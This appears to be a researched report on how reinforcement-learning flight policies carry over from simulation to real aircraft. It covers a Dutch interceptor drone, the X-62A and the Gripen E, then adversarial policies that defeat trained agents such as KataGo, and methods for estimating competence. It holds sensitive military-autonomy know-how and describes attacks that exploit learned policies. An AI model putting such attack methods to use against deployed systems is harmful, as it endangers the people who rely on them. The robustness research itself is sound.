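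The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in its simulator and on the real vehicle. If a policy wins 90 per cent of its simulated fights and would win 70 per cent of the same fights in the air, the gap is 20 percentage points. It has many causes. The real airframe may turn or stall differently from the simulated one. Commands take time to reach the control surfaces, which take time to move. Sensors miss targets, misjudge distances and report things that aren't there, and data may reach the policy less often than it did in training. A real opponent may also do something no simulated opponent did.

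### A drone that learned to intercept drones

Manufacturers rarely publish how these problems affected their aircraft. A small research drone from the Netherlands is much better documented, including its failures. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a policy trained to chase and hit other drones. Delft University of Technology and a company called Dremian funded the work.

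The interceptor is a propeller-driven model aircraft with a wingspan of 1.7 metres and a camera in its nose. Onboard software draws a box around anything in the image that it classifies as a drone. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, then keeps a running estimate of the target's position and speed. The policy uses this estimate and the interceptor's own speed and orientation to set the throttle and control surfaces directly. The researchers count an interception when the aircraft comes within 3 metres of the target, which they assume is close enough for an explosive charge to work.

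To build the simulator, the researchers flew the aircraft three times and fitted a model of its flight to the recordings by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between model and measurement. The fit was mediocre. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model from the third flight scored 0.80 for lift, 0.43 for yawing moment (the turning force that swings the nose left or right) and 0.11 for side force. The researchers judged this good enough because they planned to use domain randomisation.

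Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics, sensors and scenarios during training, so that reality should fall somewhere within the range covered. Section 1's training objective was the expected reward *J*(π) in a single simulator. With domain randomisation, training looks for the policy with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

where ξ is one set of simulator settings, such as a particular lift, wind and sensor delay, and *p* is the distribution from which the program draws a new set for each practice run. A policy that depends on one exact value of lift does badly on this average, so training favours policies that cope with many values.

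The researchers used a central value of 2.90 for the rate at which lift grows as the nose rises, and planned to widen the range around it in stages, up to 30 per cent either way. Limits on computing stopped training one stage short, at 25 per cent, so the policy that flew had practised with values from about 2.2 to 3.6. The second and third measurement flights gave 3.11 and 2.85, which are inside that range. The first gave 1.34, far below it, although the angle of the airflow on that flight was only an estimate.

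The researchers also added errors to the simulated camera. Its bounding boxes jittered, stayed wrong for about a second at a time and arrived up to 0.06 seconds late. At first the camera missed the target in random single frames, but the filter easily smoothed over those gaps. The researchers then switched to longer blackouts, averaging up to 0.7 seconds, and the policy learned to fly more cautiously.

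A policy cautious enough to work for every airframe in the range can't get the best performance from the real one. Van Hamersveld and colleagues suspect that a narrower range might have been enough.

### What the randomisation missed

Randomising the simulation prepares a vehicle only for conditions that somebody thought to vary, and only if they varied them widely enough. In training, the update rate varied between 40 and 50 readings a second, but on early flights the interceptor's software delivered only 10 to 20.

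At 10 readings a second, the policy may be acting on an attitude measurement that is a tenth of a second old. If the aircraft is rotating at 2 radians per second, the rate at which the training penalty for fast rotation reached its maximum, it turns about 11 degrees in that time. At 50 readings a second, it turns only about 2 degrees between readings. The software uses the aircraft's attitude to convert the camera picture into a target position, so an 11-degree error would misplace a target 100 metres away by about 20 metres.

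The researchers made the vehicle more like the simulator by changing its onboard software to deliver readings at the rate used in training. They describe this change as one of the project's key insights, and it was much easier than retraining. Developers can often find such mismatches on the ground with hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the policy runs on the real aircraft's electronics while a computer simulates the flight.

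An early version of the policy also received the time since the engagement began as an input. In training, this time never exceeded the length of a practice run. In flight, the program ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the time rose beyond the range used in training. The policy became unpredictable until the researchers removed this input, which it had not needed.

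Simulated runs also ended as soon as the interceptor reached its target. When the real aircraft flew through a virtual target, the run continued and the policy made an aggressive manoeuvre to get the target back into view. This doesn't matter for an interceptor that explodes, but it could for one that is meant to return.

### Its results in simulation and in flight

In simulation, the interceptor's success rate depended heavily on the angle of approach. In 144 runs for each angle, it reached 83.3 per cent of targets (120 runs) when chasing from behind, the situation it mostly met in training. It reached 57.6 per cent (83 runs) head-on and 47.2 per cent (68 runs) at 45 degrees.

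The researchers began the flight tests by projecting a virtual target into the camera feed. The aircraft, wind and controls were real, but the detector couldn't fail, so they could largely rule out the camera as the cause if the interceptor missed. Then they flew against a second drone of the same type, whose pilot had instructions to evade.

| Target | Attempts | Counted as interceptions | Known failures |
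|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | One turned away about 70 m from the target |
| Virtual, moving at 8 m/s | 8 | 4 | Two missed by 5.6 m and 7.3 m; two steered away |
| Real drone | 6 | 3 | One chased a bird or another aircraft |

The three successes against the real drone are better described as "three promising attacks out of six" than as "three interceptions". Pilots broke off each attack to prevent a collision, and the target's flight log had failed 17 seconds after launch. From still images, the researchers estimate distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, all outside their own 3-metre threshold. They argue that the aircraft came closer than the stills show, which is likely, since the stills come from before the closest moment and the pilots were steering away. Three successes in only six attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per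 cent.

The simulation also left out false detections, although it did let the camera lose the target. The real camera reported a bird (or aircraft) as the target, and the operators watching the feed also mistook it for the target and switched the policy on.

After the flights, the researchers found a mistake in the simulator's physics. Measured from the ground, an aircraft's acceleration is simply force divided by mass. Measured along axes that rotate with the aircraft, there is an additional term:

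$$\dot{\mathbf v}=\frac{\mathbf F}{m}-\boldsymbol\omega\times\mathbf v$$

Here **F** is the total force, *m* the mass, **v** the velocity and **ω** the rate of rotation. The program had mixed the two ways of measuring, so the extra term acted like a force opposing every turn and made turning in the simulator about twice as hard as it should have been.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, since the policy flew well despite having learned from wrong physics. That is partly fair, but the real aircraft happened to turn more easily than the simulated one. It could therefore still make the turns its policy commanded, whereas an aircraft that turned half as well as expected often couldn't. It is also worrying that none of the flight tests exposed the bug, because this shows that successful flights don't prove a simulator is right.

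In the real flight, as in simulation, the policy also swung the rudder back and forth, more strongly the farther away it estimated the target to be. This behaviour remains unexplained. The researchers tested several explanations, including that the swinging acts as an air brake or helps find a lost target, but the tests supported none of them. When they had a conventional controller operate the rudder in simulation, the interception rate hardly changed.

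The researchers trained more than 120 policies but report only on the one that succeeded in flight, so it is unknown how often policies trained this way would transfer to the real vehicle. They compared that policy with conventional guidance only in simulation, where it usually did better. Against targets flying at 20 metres per second, however, a simple rule that keeps the nose pointed at the target intercepted 91.8 per cent of them, compared with 70.2 per cent for the policy, which had trained mostly on slower targets. The interceptor's top speed is around 40 metres per second, while the Shahed-type attack drones that motivated the project exceed 250 km/h, or about 70 metres per second.

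### Dogfights on the X-62A

Developers check learned behaviour much more before flying it on a fighter than on a model aircraft, where a crash is only an inconvenience. However, they publish far less about how the fighter flights went.

In the US, most of the testing has used the X-62A, which software can fly while a crew sits in the cockpit. AI agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, performing advanced fighter manoeuvres, according to Defense Daily's *AFMC Heralds Advanced Fighter Maneuver Testing of X-62A VISTA Drone*. Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, agents then flew it in dogfights within visual range against a crewed F-16. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024.

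Shield AI supplied some of the agents and describes the process in *Autonomy for the World*, a company case study. An agent had to perform as expected in detailed simulations before it ran on real aircraft hardware, first on the ground and then in supervised flight. To qualify, it was expected to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it started with the advantage, and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. The company also scored how smoothly the agent handled the controls, how efficiently it used g-forces and how accurately it aimed.

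These thresholds were used to decide which agents were ready to fly, so they measure performance before the live flights. They are also hard to interpret because Shield AI doesn't identify the opponents used to test the agents. Beating a weak opponent 90 per cent of the time may be less impressive than beating a strong one half the time. The case study doesn't report the number of flights or the win rate against the crewed F-16, so outsiders can't compare the agents' performance in simulation and in flight.

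It does concede that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". On early flights, for example, pilots complained that the agent closed in too fast for gun shots. At a closing speed of 300 feet per second, or about 180 knots, an aircraft 3,000 feet behind its opponent has less than seven seconds before it breaks the 1,000-foot separation rule used in these tests. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to distance. Engineers added it to the training, and the company claims that precision and safety improved immediately.

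The agent may have flown exactly as it did in the simulator, where rushing at the enemy scored well and no pilot was sitting in the other aircraft. If so, its behaviour did carry over, and the problem was the training objective rather than a sim-to-real gap in the strict sense. A flight test can expose either problem, but more accurate simulator physics would not fix an agent whose reward made it too aggressive.

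### Evading missiles that weren't there

Have Remy, a US Air Force project in 2025, aimed to test whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real aircraft. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, on agents that fly an F-16 to evade incoming missiles. The project gave a Lockheed AI system direct control of the X-62A for the first time, according to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*.

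According to Aerospace America, Lockheed developed dozens of agents and trained them in simple simulators with randomised conditions. The best agents moved to a more realistic simulator, and the best of those to an even more realistic one. Simple simulators run fast enough for the huge number of practice runs that training needs, while detailed ones are better suited to checking a few agents. In the last simulator, the test pilot students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents went on to about six live flights in the autumn.

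For each test, the crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The real aircraft flew the manoeuvres, but the missile existed only in a simulation linked to the aircraft. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

Most of the time the aircraft did what the crew expected, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. Human pilots normally bank towards a turn and pull, but one agent banked right and pushed the nose away to go left. This works because pushing hard enough reverses the lift, which in a right bank then points down and to the left instead of up and to the right. The turn became a dive, and the crew floated out of their seats in negative g.

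The article doesn't say whether the agent had already flown that turn in the most detailed simulator, so we can't tell whether the turn is a success. If it had, the behaviour transferred faithfully, however strange it looked. If the turn first appeared in the air, something in the real aircraft caused behaviour that the earlier stages hadn't revealed. The turn may even have been a good way to dodge a missile, and an uncrewed aircraft can fly it without making a pilot sick.

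The participants all judged that their method had carried over to real flight. They gave no evasion rate, explaining that some scenarios were impossible to survive and that they weren't testing evasion. That is reasonable for a study of flying skills, but half of the tactical problem, the missile, was still simulated. If the model of the missile is wrong, a dodge that worked perfectly in the flights over California could fail against the real weapon, and repeating the flights against the same simulated missile would not reveal the error.

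### Intercepts with a real sensor

In April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, an AI agent on the X-62A steered towards a T-38 jet using live data from Lockheed's Legion Pod, a sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat. Earlier testing had relied on simulated target data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Using a working military sensor is progress from the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, in which agents were given their enemy's exact position.

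Lockheed reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. It doesn't report how many attempts there were, how close the agent had to get or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The announcement is therefore compatible with both a remarkable result, such as 27 intercepts in 27 attempts against an evading jet, and a rather poor one, such as 27 in 60 against a jet flying straight. The Air Force's account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), adds that the joint team finished all ground testing within three months, but it gives no success criteria either.

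An infrared sensor also works best when the sky is clear and the target isn't hiding. Clouds, flares and a second hot aircraft nearby would be a much harder test for the agent, like the bird that the Dutch drone failed to handle.

### From a single test aircraft to ordinary fighters

There is only one X-62A, which limits how much flight data anyone can collect. The VENOM programme converts standard F-16s instead. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion does not change the jet's core software, and the pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA published no flight count, tactics or results, and it presents the flights mainly as a step in building test infrastructure. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use the fleet to test several agents and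 eventually several aircraft at once, in fights beyond visual range.

Sweden got to beyond-visual-range flights earlier. At that range, opponents cannot see each other and rely on radar, data links and missiles, so tactics depend more on positioning and timing than on tight turns. Helsing's agent, Centaur, flew a Gripen E on three flights starting on 28 May 2025, with a safety pilot aboard. It manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, according to Saab's announcement in *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (Joint Forces News, 2025). *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (Army Recognition, 2025) dates the last flight to 3 June, but *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) dates all three to 28 May.

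The opponent was a crewed Gripen D, Felstead adds. The Week's *Saab's Gripen E fighter jet lets AI to take full control* (2025) reported that the testers changed the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off the data that Centaur received from command and control. Cutting off data is a good test because an enemy would try to do the same by jamming. Saab and Helsing called the flights successful, but the published accounts don't record how the engagements ended or whether Centaur did worse without the data.

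In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had been flying its own agents on the Gripen E for around two years. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports Saab's claim that the flights validated skills learned over millions of simulated hours. The claim comes without a flight count, opponent or result. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that only the customer's ability to absorb them was holding them up. He was more careful in another interview, quoted in Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, where he called turning the flights into a reliable capability "the harder question".

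Saab also has access to a new computing centre that, AIN reports, can run a one-hour test flight a billion times in the period in which its older computers managed 1,200. That will speed up training enormously. It won't close the sim-to-real gap by itself, because the error in a measured success rate has two parts:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{sim}}-J_{\mathrm{real}}=\left(\hat J_{\mathrm{sim}}-J_{\mathrm{sim}}\right)+\left(J_{\mathrm{sim}}-J_{\mathrm{real}}\right)$$

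The left side is the difference between the rate that the developers measured in simulation and the true rate in the air. The first bracket on the right is the error due to chance, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. For a policy that wins half its fights, it is typically about 1.4 percentage points after 1,200 runs and 0.002 points after a billion. The second bracket is the sim-to-real gap, and running the same simulator more often doesn't change it. The extra computing helps with the gap only if Saab uses it to simulate more varied conditions, or to run a simulator corrected with data from the Gripen's flights.

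### The opponent is still missing

Together, the campaigns are strong evidence that learned control transfers to real vehicles. Policies have flown a 3-kilogram drone, the X-62A and an operational type of fighter, and in most runs the small errors in their simulators did not add up to a loss of control. The Dutch interceptor was trained with a mediocre aerodynamic model and faulty physics, and should have failed completely if trained policies were as brittle as many engineers once feared. How often transfer works is much harder to estimate, because developers choose which agents to fly and which flights to announce. Of the campaigns described here, only the Dutch one comes with a proper count of failures.

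There is far less evidence about whether tactics carry over. How well a tactic works depends on what the opponent does, and in these tests the opponent was always cooperating to some extent. The pilots of the crewed F-16 and Gripen D flew for the same test team and under safety rules. The pilot of the Dutch target drone tried to evade, but his aircraft flew a rectangular route whenever he let go of the sticks. None of these pilots had spent months studying the policy for weaknesses, as an enemy who captured or observed enough of the autonomous aircraft would.

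Randomisation is not much help in preparing a vehicle for an enemy's tactics, because nobody knows which quantities to vary. With a physical property such as an aircraft's lift, an engineer can measure it, estimate the uncertainty at 25 per cent and train across that range. James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's AI air combat work, acknowledged in the VENOM announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war.

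### Boats and ground vehicles

None of these results automatically carries over to boats or ground vehicles. Waves and mud are hard to model, so training would have to randomise the surface as well as the vehicle. But a boat or ground vehicle can usually stop when something goes wrong, so its developers can tolerate more failed tests.

Reports of autonomous boats or vehicles crashing in tests need the same careful reading as reports of successes, because operators or programmed routes steer many of these craft. A crash counts against learned tactics only if a trained policy was in control and chose the manoeuvre that caused it. A lost data link, a jammed rudder or a faulty detector can also cause a crash. On the Dutch interceptor, several failures looked the same from the ground, with the aircraft turning away from its target. Van Hamersveld and colleagues concluded that two of them probably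 happened because the filter's position estimate had gone far outside the range used in training. They could only guess why the aircraft turned away at 70 metres in another run, because nobody had recorded the filter's output on that flight.

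## How well can a response to a new situation be predicted?

Engineers can often estimate how well a learned policy will perform in a new mixture of familiar conditions. Their estimates become unreliable when a situation contains something that was absent from training. An opponent who looks for a policy's weaknesses can defeat it, even if it beats every human expert.

Predicting a response can involve several tasks. Before deployment, engineers want to know what the policy will do. During an operation, the vehicle's software may have to forecast whether the policy will succeed, or detect that the situation is unlike anything in training. A system can do one of these tasks well and the others badly. For instance, it may correctly flag an aircraft as unfamiliar but be unable to predict whether the policy would defeat it.

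A policy is a formula, so engineers can compute its command for any observation they can write down, but they can't check every possible observation. If an observation contains 20 numbers and each can take only ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible observations, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 3 million years. Each command also changes the next observation. Engineers therefore test a sample and assume that the policy behaves similarly for observations between the ones they tested.

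### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that a policy meets in use and those it met in training. If situations fall into kinds, the overall failure rate is

$$R=\sum_k w_k\,r_k$$

where *w*ₖ is the share of situations that are of kind *k* and *r*ₖ is the policy's failure rate in them. Suppose a policy fails in 2 per cent of fights in clear air and 30 per cent of fights in haze (invented numbers). If 5 per cent of its practice fights had haze, it failed in 3.4 per cent of them overall. In a theatre where half the fights have haze, the same policy fails in 16 per cent.

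An engineer who has measured both failure rates and knows the local weather can predict that 16 per cent. The Dutch interceptor drone faced this milder kind of shift when it approached simulated targets from angles it had rarely practised. An engineer can use its measured success rates to forecast its results for any mixture of those angles.

The calculation cannot be done for a kind of situation that nobody included in training or testing, because there is no *r*ₖ for it. In combat, the enemy also strongly influences the shares *w*ₖ. An enemy that notices the policy does badly in haze will choose to fight in haze.

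### New combinations and new kinds

A policy that has trained in crosswinds and against fast targets, but never both together, may do well when they are combined because training on each has already shaped its weights, but this is not guaranteed. A weapon or type of opponent that was missing from training is harder to handle, and sometimes the policy's inputs cannot represent it. The AlphaDogfight observation described exactly one opponent, so if a second had appeared, the policy would have had no input for it and would have flown as if it were not there.

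DARPA's SAIL-ON research programme has tried to define novelty more exactly. Under the programme's definition, which appears in *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles for testing AI agents, a situation is novel if it violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world, whether or not anybody wrote that assumption down. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's levels of novelty as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at a US Navy laboratory and their partners have begun to match these levels to military examples.

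An opponent with unfamiliar goals may be the hardest kind of novelty for a vehicle to handle, because its sensors may not detect anything unusual. A pilot who intends to ram looks like any other attacker until the last few seconds. If a policy trained only against opponents that tried to survive, it may have learned to rely on them turning away.

Neural networks also tend to give a confident output for an input they have no basis for judging. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, explains that a classifier trained on a closed list of classes assigns examples of unknown classes to known ones. A network that can answer only "tank", "truck" or "car", with scores that must add up to 1, has to divide that 1 among the three even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. A policy has the same limitation, since it produces a rudder command whatever the input.

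Further training can restore some of the lost performance. *NovGrid* (2022) describes an agent that learned by trial and error in a simple grid world. After the researchers changed that world, the agent recovered with more practice, but slowly. The paper distinguishes this recovery from resilience, which is how much better than random the agent performs after the change without any more practice. Resilience matters more for an armed vehicle, because developers normally freeze a policy before deployment and the vehicle could be destroyed in its first fight.

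### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the floor

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a policy's weak points. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how much difference this makes in *Adversarial Policies*. They trained new opponents solely to beat simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps.

Here is why that is feasible. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state *s* and both players' actions. If the victim's policy π_ν never changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the scenery:

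$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

*T* gives the probabilities of the next state, *a*_α is the attacker's action and *a*_ν is the victim's, drawn from its policy. The attacker can then be trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the victim's defeat as the reward. This requires playing against the victim, but not access to the inside of its network. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

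In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47 per cent of the time, but the attacker, playing as the blocker, did so 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, despite having a clear path to the line.

The researchers then blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of the time against the attacker, but it lost 78 per cent of the time against the ordinary blocker, which was worse than when it could see. The attacker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, with hardly any physical obstruction.

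Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner lost simply because it had never seen an opponent lie down. They used opponents that moved at random or stayed limp, which are equally strange. These won less than 1 per cent of the time in the running game and in a sumo game, although they won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time in a penalty shootout. Most of the victims could cope with strange behaviour that nobody had optimised against them. This is encouraging for situations that are new by accident, but a developer who tests a policy only against odd opponents could wrongly conclude that it is robust.

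### A Go program that beats champions and loses to a trick

The robots were not especially skilled, so a better policy might not have this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo has a network trained by self-play, which it combines with a search through possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

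The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a simple programmed rule to stop KataGo from ending games too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against this protected version, and it learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then capture the ring.

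This second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attack took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, which was more than the first attack took.

Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then used it unaided to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Although people had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

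KataGo's network estimates the chance of winning as well as choosing moves, but these estimates did not help predict its losses either. In the games it lost to this attack, the estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and fell sharply just before the capture, often only one move before.

### Why skill was not enough

Self-play improves the average result over the opponents that training supplies. Robustness depends on the worst result over all the opponents that could exist. Writing *W*(π, *o*) for the win rate of policy π against opponent *o*, and ρ for the mixture of opponents in training, these are

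$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho}\left[W(\pi,o)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{o}W(\pi,o)$$

and the first can be close to 1 while the second is close to 0. Suppose a fatal position comes up in one practice game in a million. Losing every such game lowers the average win rate by 0.0001 percentage points, so training has almost no reason to correct the fault. An opponent who can steer the game into that position wins every time.

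Self-play can also hide the fault. If KataGo's network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, neither of the two copies playing each other will try to capture one, so the mistake never leads to a loss in the practice games.

Go experts had some reason to expect the stronger player to beat the weaker. Go involves no chance, and researchers had argued that skilled players of such games increasingly fall into a simple ranking. Wang and colleagues instead found a cycle in which the attacker beats the Go program KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

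### Attempts at defence

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from almost nine in ten to about one in ten, but the retrained runner could no longer handle an ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, although the ordinary blocker now beat it 57 per cent of the time, up from about 48. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original attacker had, this time by tripping the runner up.

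KataGo's developers had more resources. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker soon did worse, winning none of its 50 games at one setting. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at a later stage and added two of their own. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns at retraining for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old one was responsible for the fault. New attackers then did as follows:

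| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defended KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had already met. The separately trained attacker's win rate also fell, from 81 per cent to 4 per cent, when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But that attacker was trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won with another version of the ring attack, which human players find no harder to handle than the original. KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that rings can be captured.

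Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against a known attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, looking for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest that faster searches for attacks, or training with a more varied population of opponents, might eventually close the gap. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that, after far more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing, but nobody has yet shown this.

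Recent work on other tasks suggests that developers can't rely on a standard set of attacks to find a policy's weaknesses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended policies against 432 learned attackers, which differed only in their training settings. There was little overlap between policies in which attackers ranked in the strongest 5 per cent, or about 22. An attacker that had little effect on one policy could be among the most damaging to another, so a policy that withstands the attackers that work best against others may still be vulnerable to different ones.

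### What would be different in combat

None of these experiments involved an armed vehicle, and their win rates don't carry over to one. An enemy would find parts of the attack harder, because the attackers in the experiments practised against the actual victim millions of times. To do the same, the enemy would need a captured vehicle, stolen software or a good imitation. When Wang and colleagues tried their ring attacker on two other strong Go programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games. The human expert did far better because he understood the idea and could adapt it, and enemy pilots could do the same if they saw the autonomous aircraft often enough.

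Physical constraints also limit what an attacker can do. A simulated blocker can lie on the floor without penalty, whereas an aircraft has to stay in the air and out of the line of fire. In the sumo game, where a player who falls loses, attackers beat one victim most of the time but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. Attacks were much less successful against four-legged robots, where the victim observed 15 numbers about the attacker's position instead of 24. A single enemy aircraft might be described by nine numbers (three each for position, velocity and attitude), which leaves an attacker less to manipulate. That advantage could disappear if the policy uses raw camera images or has to deal with twenty drones at once.

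Other differences favour the attacker. If hundreds of aircraft use one policy, a trick that works on one of them works on all of them until the next update, and developers have to repeat their checks for each update. KataGo could reduce its losses by searching for longer, because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does. A policy that sets an aircraft's controls has only a fiftieth of a second for each decision, and it has no exact rules for predicting what the enemy's next move will do.

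### How software can estimate its own competence

If engineers can't predict every response in advance, the vehicle could at least estimate, moment by moment, how much to rely on its policy. The four main ways to do this each depend on an assumption that can fail in a new situation.

Developers can train an ensemble, several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and measure how much their outputs disagree. If five networks recommend nearly the same turn, the software treats the turn as reliable. If their recommendations differ widely, it treats the situation as unfamiliar. This method assumes that the networks will make different mistakes where their training gave them little guidance, but networks that share a simulator, a reward and a training method can easily make the same mistake. People used the ring attack to beat several Go programs built by different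 organisations, so an ensemble of those programs might well have wrongly agreed that the ring was safe.

Another approach measures the distance from the training data. The software compares the current input, or the pattern of activity it causes inside the network, with a statistical model of the patterns recorded in training. One common measure is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

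where φ(*x*) is the pattern for input *x*, μ is the average pattern in training, and Σ describes how the patterns usually vary. An input that differs from the average in a way that was common in training gets a small distance, and one that differs in an uncommon way gets a large one.

This method assumes that situations at a greater distance from familiar ones are more dangerous. Gleave and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to their victims' networks and found that the attackers caused the least familiar patterns, so a detector might have caught them. But opponents moving at random caused patterns that were almost as unfamiliar, and in two of the three games the victims beat those opponents more than 99 per cent of the time. In sumo, even other normally trained opponents looked as unfamiliar as random ones. The method also misses novelty that the sensors don't show, such as a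 familiar-looking fighter with a longer-range missile.

A learned success predictor is a second model, trained on records of when the policy succeeded and failed. Its predictions can reflect how difficult a situation is as well as how unusual, but they rely on the link between conditions and success staying the same. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances comes from a predictor of this kind, trained on the results of self-play. The 99 per cent figure was probably quite accurate for opponents that play like KataGo.

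Such a forecast also needs a definition of success. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes a self-assessment framework in which human evaluators set the standard and the agent's prospects are then compared with it. The definition matters because an interceptor might have an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target but only a 50 per cent chance of hitting it without endangering anyone below.

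Conformal prediction is the only one of the four that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose developers make 99 test flights and record how wrong the software's estimate of the target's distance was on each. They sort the errors, and the 90th smallest is 12 metres. On the next flight, the software reports its estimate plus or minus 12 metres. If that flight is drawn from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the true distance lies within the reported range. In general, for *n* past errors and a permitted failure rate α,

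$$P\left(e_{n+1}\le e_{(k)}\right)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where *e*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up.

The guarantee holds even for a badly trained network, though its ranges will be wide. But it requires exchangeability, which means that the probabilities would be the same wherever the new flight fell in the sequence. An enemy jammer that triples the errors breaks that condition, yet the software still reports plus or minus 12 metres. Some versions can correct for a shift if they are given either information on how the conditions have changed or prompt feedback on which past forecasts were wrong, but a vehicle in combat may get neither.

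The 90 per cent is also an average over situations. If ordinary flights make up 95 per cent of the total and the range is right in 95 per cent of them, it is right in just over 90 per cent of all flights (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), even if it is wrong in every unusual one.

### Results from DARPA's programmes

DARPA has funded research on both self-assessment and novelty. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program, now complete, aimed to build learning systems that could report which strategies they had learned and where those strategies applied. According to DARPA's *CAML*, the reports would help operators decide how much autonomy to grant the systems.

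The defence company BAE Systems developed software for the programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company said in Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* that the first release could detect an environment for which a system had no training. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports the software's results on a network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

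The software identified more than 95 per cent of the conditions that affected the network's competence. In 90 per cent of trials, it correctly predicted which "strategy" (a group of similar activity patterns) the network would use. Its performance forecasts scored 80 per cent with a rough summary of the conditions and 99 per cent with all the detail.

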